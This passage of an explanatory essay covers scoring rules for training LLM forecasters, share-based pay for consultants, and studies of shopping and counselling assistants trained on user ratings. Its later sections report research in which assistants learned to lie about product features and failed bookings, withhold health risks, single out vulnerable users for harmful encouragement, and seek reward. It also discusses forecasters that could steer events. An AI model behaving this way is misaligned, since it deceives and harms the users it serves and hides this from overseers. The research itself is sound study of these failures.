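All five rules are strictly proper. Three of them were the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores. The other two belong to a family that lets the designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

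| Scoring rule in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The last column is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't happen. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and training with the logarithmic or quadratic score roughly doubled that margin. All five improvements in the Brier score were statistically significant.

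Apart from Beta(8,8), the scoring rules produced about equally accurate forecasters. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and quadratic scores, the tiny difference in Brier score between them changed direction. The logarithmic score still produced better calibration on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the quadratic score, although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best quadratic run.

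The models differed more clearly in the kinds of errors they made than in the size of those errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the errors into a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, failure to use relevant information, and random scatter. Models trained with the quadratic score used more of the relevant information, while those trained with the logarithmic score had less scatter and less tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. This pattern held across the repeated runs, but only for one model and one set of questions.

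Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize each mistake, which affects what a model learns before training stops. Tan and colleagues found that proper rewards that punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence mostly left their models more overconfident. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports steadier training with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. Turtel and colleagues kept forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped those penalties.

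### How accurate the best forecasters are

Mantic trained the same open model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on a test from the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

Mantic collected the background research before training began. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a model with 35 billion parameters search the web during training, so the Brier reward also shaped its research. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score on 265 Polymarket questions was 0.254, ahead of four general models, including the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256.

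That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.250. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those where the market price was between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189. Seeing the market price helped the models several times as much as training did, and with it they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215.

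*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on other questions. Its model, also with 35 billion parameters, scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, against 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the market. It also scored 0.151 on ForecastBench, another set of forecasting questions, the best of the tested systems. But its reinforcement learning rewarded good research and reasoning rather than accuracy, using grades from another language model that was not shown the outcomes. Chai and colleagues chose this reward because whether a forecast turns out right is an unreliable sign of how well it was reasoned. In a sample of forecasts, attempts with flawed reasoning were right about as often as the others. Such a reward can't favour predictable events, but the model may learn to produce reasoning that gets high grades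 even when it is flawed.

The best AI forecasters now roughly match skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar finding on ForecastBench. However, these results provide little evidence about accuracy rewards, because an AI forecaster is usually a general model with added instructions and research tools, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

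### Questions whose answers were already settled

Turtel and colleagues, Mantic, and Afifi and colleagues all trained models on events that were over before the model made its forecast. Every forecast therefore had zero influence, in the sense used in the bank-run example, and the model could not raise its score by steering events.

On settled questions with no readers, a forecaster that always reports what it believes would give the same probabilities as one that reports whatever will score best given how readers will react. Training on these questions therefore doesn't favour either forecaster, and testing on more of them can't distinguish the two. Excellent calibration in these studies is good evidence that a model reports honestly when its forecast changes nothing, but it is no evidence about what the model would publish if it expected depositors to read the forecast.

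When a model forecasts questions that have already been settled, its only shortcut is to look up the answer. To prevent this, Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material from after the cutoff date, and had another language model check each remaining result for leaks.

Training on questions about the future doesn't by itself change the incentive. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system collects about 500 questions every evening, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. It stores the models' forecasts, looks up the answers the following evening and updates the models. It discarded the roughly 36% of questions whose answers weren't available in time. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. But nobody acted on the stored forecasts, so these models had no more opportunity to steer events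 than the ones trained on old news.

### Training on forecasts that people act on

If readers do act on the forecasts, the effect depends on how the training compares attempts. Suppose the newspaper's system makes eight attempts at the bank-run question, the newspaper publishes one, and a program scores all eight against what happens to the bank. Let f be the probability of a run after publication. The expected difference in reward between attempts p₁ and p₂ is

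(p₂ − f)² − (p₁ − f)².

The event's unpredictability, f(1 − f), lowers every attempt's reward by the same amount, so it cancels out, as it does in Hudson's zero-sum contest. Training then favours the attempts closest to f. Small adjustments should lead towards an honest forecast, such as 10%, without any reward for making a run more predictable.

This protection disappears when each attempt has its own reader and outcome. For example, a school might tell each of eight similar pupils a different chance of passing an exam. Suppose a pupil who hears 60% passes 60% of the time, while one who hears 95% gains confidence and passes 95% of the time. Both forecasts are honest, but their average Brier penalties are 0.24 and about 0.05, so training strengthens the 95% forecast. It would equally strengthen a 5% forecast that discouraged a pupil into failing 95% of the time. The same problem arises if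 the developer compares each published forecast's reward with the system's average reward on other questions, instead of with the rewards for other attempts at the same question.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on live forecasts that readers acted on and then checked whether it had learned to steer their choices. The closest work is Hudson's, in which small neural networks learned to influence a simulated principal's choices. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems for future work.

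*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test that needs no new training. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then tell it that they will ignore its answer and ask again. A model that predicts simpler experiments only when told that researchers will follow its forecast may be steering toward a future that is easy to predict. A model with this tendency could still pass the test if it did not treat the researchers' statements as true.

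People have begun to act on AI forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Trades of that size can move the prices other people use as forecasts. A company that retrained its system on the results would give it practice with forecasts that people act on, which it cannot get from questions that are already settled.

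## A consultant paid in shares of the client's project

A client can reward an advisor for a good outcome as well as for an accurate forecast. Suppose a manufacturer can launch either a kettle, which would earn $100,000 on average, or a toaster, which would earn $80,000. The manufacturer doesn't know these figures and hires a consultant who does. The consultant recommends a product and forecasts its profit. The manufacturer launches that product, and the consultant's pay depends on the forecast and the actual profit.

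*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies formulas for this kind of pay. It assumes that the client always takes the action that looks best given the report, so the client can't choose by lottery, as a hospital could to test forecasts for every treatment. A decision scoring rule is proper if recommending the best action and honestly forecasting its result earns the consultant at least as much, on average, as any other report.

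A score for accuracy alone is not proper. In their example, the best action has m equally likely results, while a bad action always leads to the same poor result. Under the quadratic score, an honest consultant expects a score of 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. If the kettle were equally likely to earn any of ten different amounts, the consultant would expect 0.1 for recommending it and 1 for recommending a product certain to earn nothing.

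### Only the average can be rewarded

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no combination of pay for good results and a bonus for accuracy works perfectly. If a payment rule keeps the recommendation honest, it can strictly reward honest forecasts of only the recommended action's expected utility, meaning how good its results are for the client on average. It can't do the same for forecasts of anything else about the action, such as the variance of the profit or the probability of a particular result.

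The proof can be followed with three products that all earn $100,000 on average:

- The steady product always earns $100,000.
- The risky product earns either nothing or $200,000, with equal chances.
- The mixed product earns nothing 25% of the time, $100,000 half the time and $200,000 the remaining 25%.

A consultant will be honest only if they expect the same pay for recommending any of the three products. If recommending the steady product paid more than recommending the risky one, the consultant would still recommend the steady product after a tiny improvement made the risky one the better choice. The same argument rules out higher pay for recommending the risky product or the mixed one. We call this common amount h.

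Suppose the consultant knows that a product is steady but describes it as mixed. A mixed product is equivalent to a coin toss between a steady one and a risky one. So when the description "mixed" is true, the consultant's expected pay, h, is the average of what the consultant would earn with that description if the product were steady and what it would earn if the product were risky. Neither amount can be above h, because the consultant would then gain by lying, so both must equal h. The consultant therefore loses nothing by calling the steady product mixed.

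The consultant also gains nothing by misleading the client, so one with no other reason to mislead might still describe the risks honestly, even though the shares don't reward it. The proof also doesn't rule out punishing a consultant who says a result is impossible if that result then happens.

The restriction loses no information when there are only two possible results. A hospital that records only whether patients live or die can work out both probabilities from the average. This is why a lopsided score could give it an honest forecast for the treatment it used.

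### Why the pay has to be a share

The same argument settles the form of the pay. For a given report, expected pay can depend on the true probabilities only through the average profit. The pay after a profit of $100,000 must therefore lie exactly halfway between the pay after no profit and the pay after $200,000. Since this holds for any set of amounts, pay must follow a straight line:

pay = number of shares × profit + a fixed amount.

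The number of shares and the fixed amount may both depend on the forecast. The number of shares can't be negative, because the consultant would then do best by recommending the worst product. So, apart from some extreme cases, every proper rule gives or sells the consultant shares in the project.

Pay that rises more and more steeply with the client's gains encourages gambling. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* gives the example of pay that grows exponentially with the client's utility, which can lead an expert to prefer a risky project to a safe one that is better for the client. An ordinary bonus can have the same effect. Suppose the consultant gets 10% of any profit above $100,000. A product that always earns $100,000 then pays the consultant nothing. A product with a 40% chance of earning $200,000, and otherwise nothing, earns the client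 only $80,000 on average but pays the consultant an average of $4,000.

The simplest proper rule pays the consultant a fixed share of the profit, such as 10%. The consultant then wants the client to choose the best product, but its pay for a given product doesn't depend on the profit it forecasts.

### Selling shares at a rising price

The client can also learn the expected profit by selling shares at a price that rises with the number bought. Suppose each share pays 0.1% of the profit, so a share in the kettle is worth $100 on average. The price starts at zero and rises by $1 with each share, so n shares cost n²/2 dollars in total. The consultant gains by buying until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth.

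| Recommendation | Shares bought | Total price | Average value of the shares | Consultant's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 80 | $3,200 | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| Kettle | 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Kettle | 120 | $7,200 | $12,000 | $4,800 |
| Toaster | 80 | $3,200 | $6,400 | $3,200 |

The consultant does best by recommending the kettle and buying 100 shares, from which the client can infer that the consultant expects a profit of $100,000. Instead of trading shares, the consultant can state a forecast μ, and the client can calculate the pay as μy − μ²/2, where y is the actual profit and both μ and y are in thousands of dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this as the simplest rule that strictly rewards an honest forecast when expected profits are positive.

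The lopsided score from the hospital example is twice the score this rule gives. An advisor who forecasts a survival rate of p in effect buys 2p shares for a total price of p², and each share pays 1 if the patient lives.

The client can choose other prices, as long as they rise with the number of shares and don't depend on the recommendation. If toaster shares were cheaper, the consultant might recommend the toaster to get the discount. The price has to rise gradually, because with a single block of shares at $90 each, the client would learn only whether the consultant expects a profit above $90,000.

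### Clients who care about more than the average

Some clients would give up some profit for a safer product. Chen and colleagues also suggest paying a single expert a percentage of the profit for a recommendation, and they work out which preferences such a scheme can serve. They prove that a rule can guarantee the client's favourite action if and only if some convex function of the probabilities, with a tangent everywhere, ranks the possible gambles as the client does. The consultant's highest expected pay is always convex in the probabilities, for the same reason as the score curves of proper scoring rules.

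Average profit is a linear function of the probabilities, so it is convex but not strictly convex, and it provides no extra reward for a more detailed forecast. If the client's preferences correspond to a strictly convex function, the client can reward the consultant for an honest forecast of every probability.

A client who dislikes variance also qualifies. In thousands of dollars, let the consultant's pay be a tenth of

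y − 0.01(y − μ)²,

which is a share of the profit with a penalty for forecasting it wrongly. After an honest forecast, the average of this expression is the average profit minus 0.01 times the variance. For a kettle that earns either nothing or $200,000 with equal chances, that is 100 − 100 = 0, while for a toaster that always earns $80,000 it is 80. The consultant will recommend the toaster. That is the right advice for a client with exactly this dislike of variance, but it costs a client who cares only about average profit $20,000.

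Such a client can still pay for a detailed forecast if it accepts a small distortion. Suppose it gives the consultant 10% of the profit plus $500 times the forecast's quadratic score. Honest forecasts score between 0 and 1, so the consultant will give up at most $500 of its share to recommend a more predictable product. The client will therefore lose at most $5,000 of expected profit.

The theorem excludes some clients with reasonable preferences. For example, a housing office with one flat and two equally deserving applicants may prefer tossing a coin to simply choosing either one. A convex function cannot assign the coin toss a higher value than both certain choices, so no rule of this type can guarantee that an expert will recommend the toss.

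### Several consultants and no bets on failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a client who lets several consultants trade shares in the project, as in a stock market, must forbid short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own and profit if the price falls. Suppose everyone expects the kettle to earn $100,000, but one consultant discovers that it will earn only $60,000. A consultant who has sold short at $100 a share gains $40 on each share if the client launches the kettle but only $20 if the client switches to the toaster, and so has a reason to keep the discovery quiet. A consultant who owns shares has a reason to reveal it, because the switch raises the value of each share from $60 to $80.

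The restriction also prevents the client from paying consultants according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. Suppose one consultant finds that the kettle will earn $100,000, as everyone thought. Another finds that the kettle will fail but that the toaster will earn $100,000. If the two have the same expectations about what the other consultants know, they must expect the same pay, even though only the second changed the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving more shares to consultants whose information the client would have paid more for in advance, so that someone whose information is never useful could get nothing.

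These results assume that any view about the best product might still be correct, whatever the other consultants have said. If one consultant's recommendation is final, the client can score another only for accuracy, as the hospital could by having one advisor recommend and another forecast. Hudson's zero-sum contest avoids the restriction by assuming that the rivals know the same things.

When several experts can influence the outcome, paying them in a way that never rewards harmful acts can be expensive. Shi and colleagues show that in the worst case such a scheme must cost more than an ordinary one, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of experts.

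### Outbidding a private interest

So far the consultant has had no personal interest in the choice. Now suppose the consultant's brother makes parts for the toaster, and the consultant gains $1,000 if the client launches it. With a share s of the profit, the consultant expects $100,000 × s from recommending the kettle and $80,000 × s + $1,000 from recommending the toaster. It recommends the kettle only if s is above 5%.

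| Share of profit | Expected gain, kettle | Expected gain, toaster | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Toaster |
| 4% | $4,000 | $4,200 | Toaster |
| 10% | $10,000 | $9,000 | Kettle |

A 10% share produces honest advice, but the consultant is still biased because it gains $1,000 from the toaster. It would recommend the toaster if the difference in profit were less than $10,000. In general, the client can lose up to the consultant's private gain divided by its share. This limit is useful because the client only needs to know the most the consultant could gain, not which product it favours or why.

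Selling shares at a rising price would not expose the bias. A consultant who wrongly recommended a toaster over a kettle would still do best by forecasting the toaster's profit honestly. The client would see the toaster earn about what the consultant had forecast, and would never learn how well the kettle would have done.

Outbidding a private interest can cost far more than the interest is worth. The client has to pay over $5,000 to overcome a $1,000 gain because the consultant's share applies to the whole profit, not just the $20,000 difference. The client could instead offer slightly more than 5% of any profit above $80,000, with the consultant paying the same percentage of any shortfall. That would cost just over $1,000 on average, but the client would have to know roughly what the toaster would earn.

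### Cancelling the interest instead

Boutilier's compensation rules would cancel the consultant's interest rather than outweigh it. If the client pays the consultant an extra $1,000 whenever it launches the kettle, even a tiny share of the project is enough to secure honest advice.

Like the mayor, the client has to know the size of the consultant's private gain. If the gain also depends on how events turn out, the client has to know it for every combination of decision and event. The client can't safely ask the consultant, who would earn more by exaggerating its interest in the toaster.

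The client doesn't need to know the consultant's gains exactly. Boutilier shows that if the client knows each gain to within a range of width δ, the consultant can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the client uses the same point in every range, such as the lower end. A small share can outweigh this remaining bias. Suppose the client knows that the consultant gains nothing from the kettle and between $800 and $1,200 from the toaster. If the client pays $800 for launching the kettle, the remaining bias is at most $400, and a share above 2% outweighs it.

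The client could also charge the consultant for launching the toaster instead of paying it for launching the kettle. The consultant would have the same incentives when choosing which product to recommend, but it might prefer to give no advice and hope that the client chose the toaster anyway. Boutilier shows that the client may have to offer compensation as large as the biggest difference between the consultant's gains from any two decisions to rule this out, whatever the consultant believes the client would choose without advice.

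Compensation doesn't replace the share in this example. Boutilier's forecaster predicts rain, which is equally likely wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, so the mayor can combine the compensation with an ordinary accuracy score. But the consultant forecasts the result of the decision, so an accuracy score would give the consultant a new reason to prefer the more predictable product.

### Decisions of any size

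In the kettle example, a share can outweigh a private interest because the two products differ substantially. When the client can adjust a decision by small amounts, such as the size of a budget, some bias always remains.

In the model of advice without rewards, the spending department had a bias b of 0.05. If it also receives s times the principal's payoff, it behaves as if its bias were b/(1 + s). With s = 1, the bias falls to 0.025 and the department can use four messages instead of three. With s = 9, the bias falls to 0.005 and it can use ten. No finite share makes the department fully honest, because a small increase above the ideal budget barely lowers the principal's payoff.

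Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove a more general result in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*. A city asks experts how likely an extreme storm is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that would lose value if the city built barriers nearby. As long as the city's spending responds to what the experts believe, the city cannot rule out manipulation with any finite budget for paying them. The theorem covers any payment based on the reports and on whether the storm comes, including a share in how well the city's decision turns out.

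The unavoidable distortion is proportional to the experts' total stake divided by the city's budget for paying them. It also grows with the square of how strongly spending responds to the forecasts, and shrinks as the city consults more experts. The city does better if the experts' interests come from bribes. A construction company that promises an expert a percentage of the spending has to pay that percentage on all of it, even though the bribe increases the spending only slightly. With a large enough budget for experts, the city can make bribery unprofitable and get honest reports.

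### Paying for the advice itself

The department's share requires someone to measure how well the budget worked. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, consider a principal who can't do this and pays for the report instead. The principal can get fully honest reports by paying more for lower ones, which offsets the advisor's wish for a larger budget. In the example, the principal would pay 2b(1 − θ) for an honest report that the ideal budget is θ, so a report of 0.40 would earn the advisor 0.06.

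However, Krishna and Morgan prove that paying for full honesty is never the best contract. Here the payments would average 0.05, while the principal loses only 0.016 from the information missing in free advice. By their formula, the principal should pay only when the ideal budget is below about 0.23, and accept vague free advice above that. The principal's average loss, including payments, then falls from 0.016 to about 0.012. In this version of the model, the best contract never pays for advice in more than the lowest quarter of states, whatever the size of the bias.

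### Research and losses

A share also affects how much research the consultant does. If a market survey would cost the consultant $10,000 of effort and raise the client's expected profit by $40,000, the two would be better off in total if the consultant did it. But a consultant with a 10% share would get only $4,000 of the benefit and so wouldn't do the survey. The consultant would need a share above 25% to gain from doing it.

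A client who knows nothing about the cost of research may offer too small a share and miss valuable information, or offer too large a share and overpay for information that was cheap to get. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the client minimises its worst possible loss by giving a single expert half of the profit, or each of n experts 1/(n + 1). With three experts, the client would keep only a quarter of the profit. A client who knows that useful research is cheap can offer much less.

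Selling shares at a rising price has a different problem: it rewards research that can't change the decision. Suppose the consultant could find out whether the kettle will earn $90,000 or $110,000, which are equally likely. The client should launch it either way. But knowing the figure would let the consultant buy 90 or 110 shares instead of 100, which raises its expected gain from $5,000 to $5,050. With a fixed share, the consultant would gain nothing from this information. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only proper rules that never lead an expert to prefer irrelevant research to relevant research.

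Paying in shares also works only if the consultant bears losses. Suppose it gets 10% of any profit but pays nothing if the product loses money. A product that always earns $60,000 pays the consultant $6,000. One that is equally likely to earn $200,000 or lose $150,000 pays it $10,000 on average, although the client earns an average of only $25,000. If legal protections stop the client from collecting money from the consultant, a share can therefore reward gambling again.

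### A high recorded profit by any means

These results all assume that the client pays according to what it values. In practice, the client pays according to a recorded result, which a shareholder wants to be as high as possible. This is often good for the client. A consultant with shares in the kettle may help find customers for it, whereas one paid for accuracy would gain as much from making sure it failed as from helping it succeed.

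But the consultant may also be able to raise the recorded profit without helping the client. Suppose it could add $30,000 to this year's figure by moving next year's sales forward, and it values the effort and risk of doing so at $2,000. Moving the sales is worthwhile for the consultant if its share is above 6.7%. Its share must be above 5% to outweigh its interest in the toaster, so only shares between 5% and 6.7% produce both honest advice and honest accounts. If it valued the effort and risk at $1,000, moving the sales would be worthwhile at any share above 3.3%, and no share would produce both. Polymarket's bettors had the same incentive, since a larger bet made it more profitable to move the price of bitcoin.

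The measure can also be wrong when nobody tampers with it. Suppose the toaster earns $120,000 in its first year but leads to $40,000 of warranty claims in the second, and the consultant's share depends only on the first year. The toaster is still worth $80,000 to the client. But the consultant now prefers it whatever the size of the share, even without a brother in the business, and a larger share makes that preference stronger.

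The client can reduce the problem by waiting for the claims before it pays. It then has to value only the result that happens, so it doesn't need to list in advance everything that might go wrong. But it still has to notice the claims and connect them to the launch, and a consultant who already knows about them would lose money by mentioning them.

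## A shopping assistant trained on how purchases turned out

A manufacturer can pay its consultant a share of a product's profit, which it can read from its accounts. A shop can't measure the benefit of its AI assistant's advice this way, because only the customer knows how well a purchase suits them. The shop can ask customers for a rating, but it usually does so at the end of the conversation, before they have used the product. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared assistants trained on these immediate ratings with assistants trained on ratings that shoppers gave after learning how the purchase had turned out.

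### The simulated shop

The shop sold ten kinds of product, such as televisions, laptops and refrigerators. In each conversation a shopper chose among three versions of one product, which differed in price and in eight features. The assistant had a table, which the shopper could not see, that listed each feature as present, absent or not specified. Each shopper had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Some shoppers also wanted the lowest price, and some could see the prices without asking.

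Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, played the shoppers. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and then judged which shop had served it better. In one version of the experiment, it made this judgment right after the conversations. In another, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, it first received a simulated account of how its purchase had turned out. In a third, called oracle hindsight, it received the facts about all the options.

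Liang and colleagues used two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the assistants, with 10,000 comparisons for each type of training. They tried two standard methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate model to predict which conversation a shopper will prefer, then adjusts the assistant to score well with that model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

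Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, which they converted to a scale from −1 to 1. They also calculated each shopper's true utility from the table:

- A shopper who buys nothing gets 0.
- A shopper who buys a product that fails the requirement gets −1.
- Any other shopper gets the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product earns 1.

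### A television that plays 3D films

One shopper wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Television A cost $1,807 and Television B cost $1,475, and both could play them. Television C cost $953, but the table did not show whether it could.

The Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that all three sets played 3D films and that C was the cheapest. The shopper bought C. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that A and B played 3D films, that the information provided didn't specify whether C did, and that B was cheaper than A. The shopper bought B, for a utility of 1. Buying A would have given a utility of 0.82.

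At the end of the conversation, the false answer looks better to the shopper because it seems to offer the same feature for $522 less. An honest assistant has to disappoint a shopper who hoped the cheapest set would do.

### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong products

Across the test conversations, Llama-2-7B produced these averages:

| Training method | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
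|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Shoppers gave the assistants trained on immediate ratings nearly perfect marks, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. An unsuitable product scores −1 and no other result scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. Satisfaction rose and utility fell as these assistants were trained, whereas both rose for the assistants trained on later ratings. The latter's utility of 0.18 is still modest, though the highest possible average was below 1 because in some conversations none of the three products met the requirement. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses.

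The researchers tested the shop-trained models on general benchmarks of truthfulness, but did not count false claims in the shop itself. On one set of hallucination tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On another, in which a model must spot invented answers to questions, the scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58, in the same order. Guessing would score about 0.50 on a yes-or-no test like this, so the model trained on immediate ratings did no better than chance.

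Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, asked an assistant about the required feature or the price, and chose whether to buy. The answers came from versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

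| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in the last three rows were highly significant. In the first row, people were hardly more satisfied at first with the assistant that had learned to please. The simulated shoppers may have been easier to impress than real ones. In a separate check, the simulated shopper's preference between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and matching the majority's preference does not show that simulated and real shoppers give equally generous ratings. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and bought nothing with their own money, so their second ratings reflect reading that a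 television lacked a feature rather than owning the television.

### Why the later rating is harder to inflate

A shopper who rates advice right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and that prediction depends partly on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues use the term "foresight value" for the utility the shopper expects, given their beliefs after the conversation. The assistant can increase it by recommending a better product or by raising the shopper's hopes. Training reinforces whichever approach raises the rating, and raising hopes does so even when the shop has nothing suitable to sell.

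The hindsight value replaces the shopper's prediction with an outcome from a world model, here a language model that simulates what happens next. The world model's instructions can leave out what the assistant said, so a false claim that television C plays 3D films cannot make the simulated television play them. The claim can still persuade the shopper to buy television C, which lowers the later rating.

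The simulation does not have to be very accurate for this to work, because its mistakes do not depend on the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues checked this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. Utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

In Della Penna's terms, an immediate rating has high leakage because the advice influences how the shopper rates it. Waiting until the shopper has used the product reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it, because the shopper still remembers the conversation and may rate a charming assistant higher than the product justifies.

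Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer wait makes the rating more reliable. Suppose the benefits of a purchase arrive in steps, each counting a fraction γ as much as the one before, and the rater has seen N steps. The later steps can then change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible result in one step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem assumes that the rater sees what happened and judges it by fixed preferences. An assistant that can influence either has another way to raise its rating.

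### What a satisfied customer may not know

A buyer usually learns about the product they bought but not about the others. Liang and colleagues give an example of a failure in which a shopper choosing among three dishwashers wanted the cheapest one with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Dishwasher A, at $950, and dishwasher B, at $770, both had adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable. The shopper bought A, found that it had adjustable racks, and so had no reason to complain. A full account of all three machines would have shown that the shopper overpaid by $180.

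Participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. That rating would therefore not have corrected an assistant that wrongly told them the shop had nothing suitable. Similarly, the hospital's advisor could lie about the treatment that nobody would receive without being caught.

Language models had already learned to use this kind of gap in an experiment published two months before *RLHS*. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

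Users rating the assistant on the day of travel would have marked it down for that lie. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A later rating might not reveal this, because someone who stays at home never learns how the trip would have gone.

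### When the advice shapes the experience

Another setting in the same work comes closer to rating by results. A user who was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the assistant for advice, made a choice, experienced the result, and then continued the conversation. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that the harmful choice was pleasant in the short run, which led to better ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users made the harmful choice.

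These users did rate the advice after acting on it, but they rated it before the damage occurred, and the assistant could influence which experience they had. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting is unrealistic, since most people would not enjoy these experiences so reliably, but argue that an assistant might still find the few who would.

Their evidence comes from a simulated counselling service where only some users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when these were 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. Harm concentrated in so few users might not show up in average satisfaction or average utility, the main measures in the shop.

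Liang and colleagues' assistants could not influence what happened after the sale, because a separate model simulated it. A real assistant might keep talking to its customers. It could help the owner of television C set it up properly, which would be a good way to earn a better rating. It could also persuade the owner that 3D films are not worth watching. The owner might then sincerely rate the purchase highly, although the television would still not meet their original requirement. The experiment's measure of utility would record that failure because the requirement is fixed in the table, but a shop that collects only ratings would miss it. Rewarding the assistant for the approval of an overseer who judges the advice itself would avoid rewarding such changes of taste, but it would not use the information about how the purchase turned out.

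### The rewarded goal or the goal of being rewarded

So far the problem has been that the rating is a flawed measure of what shoppers want. Another problem is that the same ratings can teach an assistant different things. One assistant might give honest advice because training strengthened its honesty, while another might learn to work out what the rater will reward and do that. As long as raters reward honesty, the two give the same answers, so training doesn't favor either one. But if the second assistant learned that the shop had gone back to immediate ratings, it would start exaggerating again.

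A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Williams and colleagues had a counselling model that training had rewarded for harmful advice. When they had it reason before answering, it nearly always justified that advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) look at behaviour instead in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its belief about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

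The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards Python code with single quotation marks and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then write code. The grader and users must disagree because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

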